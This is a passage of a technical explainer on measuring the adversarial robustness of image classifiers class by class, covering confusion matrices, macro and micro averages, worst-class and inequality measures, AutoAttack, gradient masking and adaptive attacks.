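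Low precision sometimes comes almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix. In a four-class example from Grandini and colleagues, the model assigns 182 items to the smallest class but only five belong there, a precision of 3%. Of the other 177, 166 come from a single class. The precision alone suggests that the model can barely recognise the small class, whereas the matrix shows one specific confusion that someone could investigate.

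Under attack, classifiers tend to confuse similar classes. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) records how often PGD causes CIFAR-10 images of each class to be misclassified as each other class, for networks with and without adversarial training. In the adversarially trained network, the attack caused confusion more easily among the six animal classes than between animals and vehicles. A cat misclassified as a dog and a cat misclassified as a truck lower the TPR for cats equally, so two networks with the same TPR could differ a good deal in how harmful their errors are.

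How to read an off-diagonal cell depends on the attack. An untargeted attack puts each item in exactly one cell, so each row adds up to the size of the class. With the original model, the attack happened to end in B for 20 items of C, but this count doesn't show how many an attacker could have pushed into B deliberately. To measure that, the tester has to run a targeted attack from C to B, and a separate one for every other pair that matters. *Clustering Effect* includes such tests, with each of the nine wrong classes as the target. The success rates in a row can then add up to more than 100%, because an attacker may be able to make the model label the same cat image as a dog in one test and a frog in another.

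### Raising a class's TPR by assigning it more items

Suppose the trainer notices C's low TPR and retrains again, giving errors on C more weight. Under attack, this second invented model assigns 360 of the 600 items of A to A, 50 to B and 190 to C. Of the 300 items of B, it assigns 60 to A, 150 to B and 90 to C. Of the 100 items of C, it assigns 25 to A, 15 to B and 60 to C.

| Score under attack | Original | Retrained | Retrained with more weight on C |
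|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.550 | 0.740 | 0.570 |
| TPR of A | 0.600 | 0.850 | 0.600 |
| TPR of B | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| TPR of C | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Items assigned to C | 190 | 55 | 340 |
| Precision of C | 0.211 | 0.364 | 0.176 |
| F1 of C | 0.276 | 0.258 | 0.273 |

C's TPR has risen to 0.60, from 0.40 for the original model and 0.20 for the first retrained model. C's TPR alone is a misleading measure of the defence, because the model now predicts C for about a third of the test set, and more than four in five of those predictions are wrong. A and B have lost everything they gained from the first retraining. C's F1 is almost the same for all three models, despite the differences in TPR.

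A model that labels every input C has a TPR of 1 on C, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18. That F1 is a useful baseline for the scores above, none of which is much higher.

Real defences that favour weak classes involve a similar trade-off. Jin and colleagues took networks already adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and compared several methods for improving their worst class. One existing method, FRL, gives more weight and a larger margin to classes with low robust accuracy. The table shows results for two starting networks under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

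| Network | Average TPR | Worst-class TPR | Average TPR of the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, before | 52.5% | 23.2% | 55.8% |
| First network, after FRL | 50.0% | 35.4% | 51.6% |
| Second network, before | 56.2% | 25.8% | 59.6% |
| Second network, after FRL | 46.5% | 27.7% | 48.6% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because the ten test classes are the same size. On the first network, the worst-class TPR rose by 12 points and the other nine classes lost about four points each on average, which many users would accept. On the second network, the worst-class TPR rose by only two points and the others lost 11.

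The worst-class TPR can be raised without lowering the average. Jin and colleagues' own method adds a penalty based on the whole confusion matrix instead of weighting classes directly. On the first network, it raised the worst-class TPR to 36.3% and the average to 53.5%. On the second, it raised the worst-class TPR to 37.0% but lowered the average by 1.5 points. A tester would also need the worst class's precision to tell whether its TPR rose because the network recognises the class better or because it predicts the class more often.

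### Attacking one class or every class

In the example, the attacker manipulated all 1,000 items, but many tests attack only one class, often for good reason. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that defenders of a malware detector may only care about malicious programs that are classified as benign. An attacker has little to gain from making a harmless program look like malware, so the tester may not manipulate the harmless programs.

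The choice of protocol does not affect the TPR of the attacked class, as long as the attack treats each item separately, because the TPR depends only on the row for that class. Precision also depends on the false positives, which come from the other rows. Those rows contain clean items in one protocol and attacked items in the other. The scores for class C are as follows.

| Score for C | Original, all attacked | Original, only C attacked | Retrained, all attacked | Retrained, only C attacked |
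|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| False positives | 150 | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| Precision | 0.211 | 0.615 | 0.364 | 0.400 |
| F1 | 0.276 | 0.485 | 0.258 | 0.267 |

When the attacker manipulates only class C, the two models' false positives stay at their clean values of 25 and 30. C's F1 then falls from 0.485 to 0.267 between the two models, though it barely changes when the attacker manipulates every class.

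Comparing F1 scores across the two protocols is an error. Changing the protocol alone raises the original model's F1 on C from 0.276 to 0.485, a far larger gain than many defences achieve. The mistake is easy to make when the baseline comes from one paper and the defended model from another, particularly if neither paper specifies which items were attacked.

An attack on one class also affects the other classes, but only their precision. If the attacker manipulates only C, the original model's TPR on A stays at 0.95, but A's precision falls from 0.966 to 0.912 because the model now labels 40 items of C as A instead of five. In *Adversarial classification* (2018), an undefended spam filter still classified the same share of legitimate mail correctly when spammers altered their messages, because the legitimate mail had not changed. A steady false-positive rate in such a test is therefore not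 evidence of robustness.

Backdoor tests are an extreme case of attacking only some classes. In Khan and Abusager's test, one poisoned random forest assigned all 1,800 clothing images marked with the attacker's white square to the target class. None of these images belonged to that class, so its precision on them is zero by construction. If a tester added the 200 clean images of the target class, precision could reach 10% at most. On clean images alone, the same model had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.84.

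Neither protocol gives a good estimate of precision in use if an attacker manipulates only some of the incoming items. Suppose the attacker manipulates every item of C and a random tenth of A and B. The original model would then make about 37 or 38 false positives for C, and its precision for C would be about 0.52, between the 0.21 and 0.62 of the two protocols. A tester with a realistic estimate of how much an attacker will manipulate can calculate precision for that mixture if both the clean and attacked matrices are available.

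Opitz recommends reporting the TPR of every class when there are only a few classes, since precision, unlike the TPR, shifts with the prevalence of the other classes. The same advice holds when studies differ in which classes they attack. Two studies' TPRs on class C are comparable if the test items, the attack and the budget match, even if one study attacked only C. Their precision and F1 are comparable only if they also attacked the same classes in the same proportions.

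## How averages hide the failure of a class

With three classes, a tester can print every score, but few people would read a table of all 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Most papers report overall accuracy instead. If every class has the same number of test images, a single ImageNet class can change that figure by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Accuracy as a weighted mean

Let $n_k$ be the number of test items in class $k$ and $N$ the size of the whole test set. The model gets $n_k \times \text{TPR}_k$ items of the class right, so

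$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,\text{TPR}_k = \sum_k p_k\,\text{TPR}_k$$

where $p_k = n_k/N$ is the prevalence of the class. Accuracy is therefore the mean of the per-class TPRs, weighted by prevalence. In the invented example with classes A, B and C, the prevalences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and retraining changed accuracy under attack by

$$0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.20 - 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.15 + 0.06 - 0.02 = 0.19$$

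The halving of C's TPR took only two points off the gain.

If the TPR of a class falls to zero, accuracy drops by $p_k\,\text{TPR}_k$, which is at most the prevalence of the class. That limit is only one point on CIFAR-100 (a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) and 0.1 points on ImageNet. Under attack the drop is usually even smaller, because the TPR was already low. If the TPR of a CIFAR-100 class falls from 28% to zero, accuracy drops by 0.28 points, and the other 99 classes cancel that drop if their TPRs rise by slightly less than 0.3 points on average.

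*Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network with an overall robust accuracy of 28.2%. Under attack, the network misclassified all 100 test images of its worst class.

Two defences can also have nearly the same average robust accuracy but very different accuracy on their worst class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of several defences on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. Standard adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 46.4%, and FRL, which favours weak classes, reached 46.5%. The worst-class TPR was 16.8% for standard adversarial training and 28.1% for FRL. Standard adversarial training made up the difference by averaging about one point higher on the other nine classes.

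### Micro-averaged F1 is accuracy under another name

To calculate a micro-averaged F1, the tester adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes and puts the three totals into the F1 formula. This sounds like a richer measure than accuracy, but when each item has one true label and gets one predicted label, the two are identical. Every error counts once as a false negative, for the class the item belongs to, and once as a false positive, for the class the model chose. With $T$ correct answers and $E$ errors,

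$$\text{micro-}F_1 = \frac{2T}{2T + E + E} = \frac{T}{T+E} = \text{accuracy}$$

For the original model under attack, micro-averaged F1 is 1,100/(1,100 + 450 + 450), or 0.55. Opitz proves that micro-averaged precision and recall also equal accuracy, so a table that lists all four measures repeats the same number. The equality does not hold if items can have several labels, or if the tester leaves a class out of the totals.

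### Macro averages

The macro average of the TPR, or macro-TPR, gives every class the same weight, whatever its size. Many papers call it balanced accuracy. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recommend it for attacked inputs in *TAET*, under the name "balanced robustness", because plain accuracy can neglect rare classes. Opitz describes macro-TPR as the probability that the model correctly classifies an item picked at random from a randomly chosen class.

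Macro-TPR gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, so C's weight rises from a tenth to a third. But on CIFAR-10, where the classes are the same size, macro-TPR equals accuracy. Gains in other classes can also still cancel a loss. In the example, C's fall lowers the macro-TPR by 6.7 points, but A's gain raises it by 8.3 and B's by 6.7.

Wang and colleagues' results include a real case, from a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has ten times as many images as the rarest. Under a 20-step PGD attack, MART, a general method of adversarial training, had a macro-TPR of 30.1%, while AT-BSL, which corrects for class size during training, had 26.9%. But on the two rarest classes, ships and trucks, MART scored only 8.5% and 9%, while AT-BSL scored 21.7% and 19%. MART had the higher macro-TPR because it did much better on the five most common classes, where its average works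 out at about 44%, compared with 31% for AT-BSL.

Macro-F1 has a further problem, which is that two formulas share the name. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, compare them. The first takes the F1 of each class and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{2\,P_k R_k}{P_k + R_k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, and $P_k$ and $R_k$ are the precision and TPR of class $k$. The second formula averages precision and TPR over the classes first, and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages:

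$$\frac{2\,\bar{P}\,\bar{R}}{\bar{P} + \bar{R}}$$

*Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021), for instance, defines macro-F1 the second way. The two formulas give different values for the confusion matrix in the example.

| Score under attack | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, or micro-F1 | 0.550 | 0.740 |
| Macro-TPR | 0.500 | 0.583 |
| Macro-F1, mean of the class F1s | 0.473 | 0.592 |
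| Macro-F1, from mean precision and mean TPR | 0.485 | 0.599 |
| TPR of C | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| F1 of C | 0.276 | 0.258 |

All four averages rise while both scores for C fall.

The two versions of macro-F1 differ by only about 0.01 here, but Opitz and Burst prove that the gap can approach 0.5. In their example, a two-class model classifies 200 of 10,200 items correctly. One class has a precision of 0.01 and a TPR of 1, the other has a precision of 1 and a TPR of 0.01, and each has an F1 of 0.02. The first formula averages the two F1 scores to 0.02, while the second gives 0.505 because precision and TPR both average about a half. The second formula never gives a lower value than the first, and the two can rank a pair of classifiers differently. Opitz and Burst recommend the first, which seems right for a test by class because the second pairs the precision of one class with the TPR of another.

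Readers often can't tell which version of macro-F1 a paper used. Opitz examined 42 papers on language-processing competitions, where macro-F1 was the most common metric, and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric. One team reported that it had developed its system without knowing that the organisers used the second version.

Opitz also mentions two other averages that are more sensitive to low scores, the geometric and harmonic means of the TPRs. In the example, the geometric mean barely changes (0.493 to 0.492), while the harmonic mean falls from 0.486 to 0.394. The choice of average can decide which system wins. In a 2017 competition to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, one of the two joint winners had TPRs of 88%, 51% and 65%, and the system in fifth place had 70%, 64% and 67%. That winner was ahead on macro-TPR by 68.1% to 66.9%, but behind on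 the harmonic mean by 65.0% to 66.8%. Both the geometric and harmonic means are zero if any class has a TPR of zero, so for Pethick and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network they would be zero whatever the TPRs of the other 99 classes.

### Measures of the worst classes and of inequality

Other measures are designed to capture the weak classes, or the differences between classes, directly. The table applies them to the example and to a third invented model, "levelled down", which lowers A's attacked TPR by 10 points and leaves B and C unchanged. Nobody would want this model, since it improves no class.

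| Measure, from the TPRs under attack | Original | Retrained | Levelled down |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPRs of A, B and C | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.85, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Range (best minus worst) | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.082 | 0.278 | 0.047 |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.163 | 0.476 | 0.101 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.089 | 0.248 | 0.048 |
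| Mean minus half the range | 0.400 | 0.258 | 0.417 |
| Largest loss in any class since the original | – | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The minimum, or worst-class TPR, is the easiest to interpret, and it reflects C's full fall. But it leaves out every other class, so if B's TPR also fell, from 0.70 to 0.21, the minimum would stay at 0.20. It also stops being useful once a class reaches zero, because it can't distinguish a network with one such class from a network with ten. This happened with three of the four training methods that Pethick and colleagues compared on CIFAR-100. When classes are small, the lowest observed score is also partly due to chance.

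Pethick and colleagues therefore also report the mean of the worst fifth of classes, which was between 6.3% and 6.9% for those three methods. Zhao and colleagues use the worst tenth on CIFAR-100, because it has only 100 test images per class. These averages are steadier than the minimum, but they can still hide the failure of a single class. If one of the 20 classes in the worst fifth of CIFAR-100 falls from 6% to zero, the average drops by only 0.3 points. The tester also picks the worst classes separately for each model, so a higher figure may mean that the old weak classes improved, or that they stayed weak while others near the bottom got better.

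The range, the variance and its square root, the standard deviation, measure how far apart the classes are. Opitz suggests reporting the variance when there are too many classes to list. The levelled-down model looks best on all three measures, because they all shrink when the best class gets worse. In the extreme case, Zhao and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network got nothing right under PGD, so the classes were equal, each with a TPR of 0%.

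Dividing the standard deviation by the mean is an attempt to fix this, since a less robust model then gets a worse score for the same spread, but it doesn't always work. Zhao and colleagues compared two versions of their training method, one with settings chosen by hand and one that adjusts them automatically. The manual version had an average robust accuracy of 45.3% and a worst-class accuracy of 24.4%. The automatic version was better on both, at 50.3% and 31.0%, but its standard deviation divided by the mean was slightly worse (0.256 against 0.251).

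The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is another relative measure. It is the average absolute difference in TPR over all ordered pairs of classes, including each class paired with itself, divided by twice the mean TPR. It uses every class, whereas the range uses only two. But halving every TPR leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't measure how robust the model is.

Subtracting a penalty from the mean combines level and spread in one number, and brings an odd side effect. Suppose the score is the mean minus $\lambda$ times the range, and the best class loses $d$ points without dropping below the second best. The mean falls by $d/K$ and the range by $d$, so the score changes by

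$$\left(\lambda - \frac{1}{K}\right) d$$

This is positive whenever $\lambda > 1/K$. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, every point the best class loses raises the score by 0.4 points.

Every measure in the table except the last describes one model at a time. Checking whether retraining harmed a class requires comparing two models, which the largest loss in any class does directly. Both the retrained and the levelled-down model score badly on it, as they should. Its weakness is the opposite of the minimum's, since it treats a fall from 90% to 80% the same as a fall from 10% to zero, so it makes sense to report both measures and name the classes they come from.

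### GF-Score

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, apply four of these measures to a per-class robustness score that requires no attack. They start from the GREAT Score, a 2024 method that estimates robustness from a model's confidence. For each image, the tester takes the model's output for the true class, a number between 0 and 1, and subtracts the highest output for any other class. Negative results become zero, and the rest are multiplied by a constant:

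$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{\sigma_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y}\sigma_j(x),\; 0\Big\}$$

Here $\sigma_j(x)$ is the output for class $j$ and $y$ is the true class. If a model outputs 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog" on a picture of a cat, the image scores 1.253 × (0.7 − 0.2), or 0.63. The score of a class is the mean over its images. The overall score is the average of the class scores weighted by prevalence, just as accuracy is the weighted average of the TPRs.

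Shah and colleagues call the score "certified" and treat $g(x)$ as a guaranteed lower limit on the change needed to alter the prediction, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. There is reason to doubt this guarantee for individual images, because the outputs depend on a setting called temperature. With softmax, the output function they use for ImageNet, lowering the temperature pushes the highest output towards 1 and the others towards 0. Every correctly classified image then scores close to 1.253, although no prediction has changed and the model is exactly as easy to attack as before. Shah and colleagues concede that the limit may be loose for models with poorly calibrated confidence, but here it may be too high.

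The score is more convincing as a way of ranking models. Shah and colleagues choose the temperature at which the scores best match the models' order by clean accuracy, and compare the resulting ranking with RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. For 17 CIFAR-10 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation from 0.66 to 0.87. The correlation was 1.0 for five ImageNet models, a very small sample.

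Their four disparity measures are:

- the Robustness Disparity Index, which is the range of the class scores
- the Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient
- Worst-Case Class Robustness, which is the minimum
- the Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score, which is the mean minus $\lambda$ times the range, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5

On CIFAR-10, cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 models and dogs in the other four. Cars were the strongest class in ten models. Because the models were trained with different methods, Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to the images themselves, such as the resemblance between cats and dogs.

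In two of the five ImageNet models, the same class scored worst, at 0.000, while the overall scores were 0.36 and 0.28. An image scores zero exactly when the model misclassifies it without any attack, so these models recognised almost nothing in that class, or did so by tiny margins. This is a failure on clean inputs, and it doesn't show that the class is unusually easy to attack. The overall score was barely affected by this failure, because with 1,000 equal classes, raising that class from zero to the highest possible score would have added only 0.001.

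The penalty's side effect also appears in these results. The model labelled Augustin2020 ranks fifth on the penalised score, with 0.271. Its best class is cars, at 0.652. If its score on cars fell to 0.588, level with trucks, and nothing else changed, its penalised score would rise to 0.297 and it would move up to fourth.

### Are more robust models less equal?

Shah and colleagues report that models with a higher overall score tend to have greater disparity between classes, and see this as evidence of a tension between robustness and fairness. Across the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the overall score does have a rank correlation of 0.90 with the range. But its correlation with the Gini coefficient, which Shah and colleagues also report for every model, is −0.81, so by that measure the more robust models tend to be more equal. Ranking the models by their robust accuracy on RobustBench instead weakens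 the correlations to 0.60 and −0.67.

| Model | Overall score | Range | Gini | Worst class | Robust accuracy on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.047 | 73.7% |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | 0.234 | 0.327 | 0.024 | 69.2% |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.142 | 0.218 | 72.9% |
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.105 | 0.335 | 78.8% |

Shah and colleagues single out Wu2020 as the fairest model because its class scores have the smallest range. But its best class scores 0.158, while the worst class of Augustin_WRN_ext scores 0.335, so every class in Augustin_WRN_ext does better than any class in Wu2020. Wu2020 therefore seems a poor choice for someone concerned about weak classes.

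The range also depends on the scale of the scores. Wu2020 and Augustin2020 have almost the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but Augustin2020's overall score is nearly five times as high, which suggests that the scores in the table partly reflect how confident a model is. If one model's scores are all five times another's, its range is also five times as large, but its Gini coefficient is the same.

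The ImageNet results follow the same pattern. From the model with the lowest overall score to the one with the highest, the range rises from 1.13 to 1.23 while the Gini coefficient falls from 0.45 to 0.30. The worst class scores at or near zero in all five models, so the range there is little more than the best class's score. Overall, the data support a narrower claim than the one Shah and colleagues make: models with higher scores have a wider absolute gap between their best and worst classes, but their worst class usually scores higher too.

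Some of these differences may be sampling error. Shah and colleagues derive a limit that holds for all class scores at once with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$|\hat{\Omega}_k - \Omega_k| \le \sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln(2K/\delta)}{4 n_k}}$$

Here $\hat{\Omega}_k$ is the measured score of class $k$, and $\Omega_k$ is the score that unlimited images from the same source would give. With ten classes, 1,000 images in each and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.069. With 1,000 classes and 50 images in each, as in ImageNet's validation set, it is 0.41, about a third of the scale. The limits for the range are twice as large, 0.14 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Wu2020's measured range of 0.111 is smaller than 0.14, so the limit does not rule out a true range of zero.

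These limits are conservative. They allow for the largest possible spread of scores within a class, and for errors in all classes together, so the actual error is normally much smaller. In a class where nearly every image scores zero, the scores hardly vary, and 50 images give a more precise estimate than the formula suggests. But the formula covers only random sampling error. The GREAT Score uses images from a generative model, and if those differ from real photographs, using more of them will not correct the resulting error.

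## Whether the test attack was strong enough for every class

If an attack fails on a picture of a cat, a better one might succeed within the same perturbation budget. A class's measured robust TPR (its TPR under attack) is therefore only an upper bound on its true robust TPR. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) reduced the robust accuracy of the network Mądry and colleagues published to 44.0%.

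An attack can miss more in one class than in another. The measured TPR of a class is its true robust TPR plus the share of its items that a better attack would have broken, so for classes $a$ and $b$

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (\text{missed}_a - \text{missed}_b)$$

A gap in measured robustness between cats and planes may come from the attack rather than the model, and so may the gap's disappearance after retraining. A weak attack also tends to exaggerate the gain from a defence. Even a simple attack often succeeds on nearly every image against an undefended model, but against the retrained model it may fail on many images where a stronger attack would succeed.

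Occasionally a proof limits how much a weak attack can overstate robustness. Croce and Hein attacked a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, whose robust accuracy was proven to be at least 93.32%. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. The gap is 64 of the 10,000 test images. Even if all 64 showed the same digit, that digit's measured TPR would be only six or seven points too high. For most networks nobody can compute such a proof, so the tester has to rely on better attacks.

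### Combining attacks item by item

The remedy is to run several different attacks and count an item as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. The tester then adds up the survivors in each class:

$$\text{robust TPR}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k}\;\min_{a \in A}\, c_a(i)$$

Here $A$ is the set of attacks, and $c_a(i)$ is 1 if the model still classifies item $i$ correctly after attack $a$ and 0 otherwise.

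Suppose one attack fools a model on 50 of 100 cat images and another fools it on 48, with 35 images in both groups. The TPR is 50% under the first attack and 52% under the second. At least one of them fools the model on 63 images, so the TPR against both is 37%. Using only the stronger attack for each class would give 50%.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends this item-by-item count, though it notes that the strongest single attack is often very close to the combined result. An extra attack can lower the measured TPR but never raise it, so the only drawback of including a weak one is the added computing time. Adding a near-copy of an attack already in the set achieves little.

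Combining attacks complicates the confusion matrix, because the classifier may label the same cat a dog under one attack and a frog under another. The simplest solution is to keep a separate matrix for each attack and use the combined count only for the TPR.

### Gradient masking

Attacks such as PGD follow the model's gradients. A model *masks* its gradients if they don't help find adversarial inputs that do exist. The attack then fails and the model looks robust.

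This can happen simply because a model is very confident. Let $z_i$ be the model's raw score (logit) for class $i$, $p_i$ the probability it computes from the scores, and $y$ the true class. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$-(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

If $p_y$ is almost exactly 1, every weight in this expression is almost 0, and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Its accuracy was 79.7% under an attack using the cross-entropy loss, but 40.2% under their full set of attacks. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD much more effective, even though it changes none of the model's predictions. Since confidence differs between classes, this masking could hide more weakness in some classes than in others.

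*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* list several warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack, which sees only the model's outputs, succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which can use its gradients.
- Random search within the budget finds adversarial inputs that gradient-based attacks miss.
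- A larger budget does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy down to zero.
- Doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy, which means that the attack stopped too early.

A tester can check all of these class by class. With an unlimited budget, for instance, the attacker could replace a cat with a picture of a dog, so the TPR for cats should fall to zero. If it stays at 10%, the attack is failing on cats, whatever the average is. On CIFAR-10, even a 0.3-point drop in overall accuracy after doubling the steps could come from a three-point drop in one class.

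Passing these checks does not prove that an attack is strong enough. Mądry and colleagues' evaluation of their network included all the tests for masking in *Obfuscated Gradients*, but Croce and Hein still lowered the network's robust accuracy by three percentage points. The automated check in *Auto-ART* (2026) missed one of 12 configurations already known to mask gradients, and 12 is too few to estimate how often it would fail on new defences.

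### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune an attack for each model. It combines four attacks, item by item:

1. *APGD with cross-entropy loss.* Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the latest steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best image found so far.
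2. *Targeted APGD.* This makes a separate run towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. It uses a different loss, described below.
3. *Targeted FAB.* This looks for the smallest change that pushes the image into a given wrong class, again for nine classes. It succeeds if the change fits within the budget.
4. *Square Attack.* This black-box attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

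The loss in targeted APGD is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a target class $t$, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$, $z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by ten, so a model can't mask this loss merely by inflating its scores.

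Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table shows their results for three CIFAR-10 models: Mądry and colleagues' network, the over-confident defence described above, and k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero.

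| Accuracy (%) | Adversarial training | Over-confident defence | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.1 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.8 | 79.7 | 40.0 |
| Targeted APGD | 44.3 | 41.2 | 32.3 |
| Targeted FAB | 44.8 | 40.7 | 79.3 |
| Square Attack | 53.1 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
| All four combined | 44.0 | 40.2 | 18.5 |
| Originally reported | 47.0 | 43.2 | 52.4 |

The black-box Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks against adversarial training, as expected. Against k-winners-take-all, it is the strongest, and FAB fails on every image, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

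### Attacks adapted to the defence

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, because an attacker who knows how a defence works can design an attack for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed such attacks for 13 published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them. Nearly all of the defences had already been tested against adapted attacks, but some of those tests reused an attack built for an earlier defence. An attack on k-winners-take-all, one of these defences, has to get around a useless gradient, because a tiny change to the image can change which outputs the defence keeps.

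Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the work of adapting attacks to each defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly challenges this with a program that searches for an attack suited to each defence. On ten of 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it was about as strong or stronger on the rest. A program can evidently do some of the adapting, but it may still miss things a determined person would find.

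### How reliable the rankings are now

The RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack, but ranks the models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. For the leading CIFAR-100 model, the two figures are 42.67% and 42.66%, so later attacks have found almost no adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

AutoAttack is less reliable for MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an operation to a network after adversarial training. MeanSparse has been applied to the top models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

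| Robust accuracy (%) | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, without MeanSparse | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, with MeanSparse | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100, without MeanSparse | 42.67 | 42.66 |
| CIFAR-100, with MeanSparse | 44.78 | 42.25 |

MeanSparse appears to add 1.6 and 2.1 points to the two networks' accuracy under AutoAttack, but it makes both slightly worse under the strongest known attack. That attack is APGD with one adaptation from *Obfuscated Gradients*. It runs the network as usual, but replaces the hard-to-differentiate operation with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. RobustBench shows only overall accuracy, so we don't know which classes account for the apparent gain.

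These rankings also say little about recent defences. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 category, the newest of them from 2024.

A well-known attack can still be a weak test, because libraries implement the same attack differently. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise a comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks. For each network, they took the lowest accuracy that any attack produced at each budget, and scored every attack by how closely it followed that curve. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute this difference to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss, so a paper should name the implementation as well as the attack.

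Some researchers shorten AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. It reports accuracies about half a point above RobustBench's. That is a small error for an average, but if it all fell in one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, that class's accuracy would be about five points too high.

### Attacks that make use of classes

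Running a targeted attack for every wrong class often finds more adversarial examples than an untargeted attack, even though any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. A targeted attack raises the score of one wrong class instead of just lowering confidence in the true one. Croce and Hein compared the two forms of APGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, and the targeted form gave a lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. For one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted form and 35.9% under the targeted form.

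AutoAttack's nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 99 on CIFAR-100 and nine of 999 on ImageNet. If a particular confusion matters, such as mistaking a pedestrian for an empty road, the tester should make sure the attack targets the wrong class in question.

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, designed an attack to find more errors in weak classes. They noticed that PGD worked poorly on images for which the model spread its confidence fairly evenly across classes. In the gradient formula above, each wrong class is weighted in proportion to its probability. If several wrong classes are about equally likely, the attack is pushed towards all of them at once and may reach none.

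Tian and colleagues' Temperature-PGD multiplies the scores by a constant, 1/T, before computing the probabilities. Suppose a picture of a cat has scores of 0.3 for dog, 0.2 for frog and 0.1 for deer, and the other wrong classes score far lower. Plain PGD gives the three classes 37%, 33% and 30% of the weight in choosing the attack's direction. With 1/T set to 50, dog gets 99%, so the attack pushes the picture almost entirely towards dog. They tried values of 2, 5, 10 and 50 for 1/T and reported the best results.

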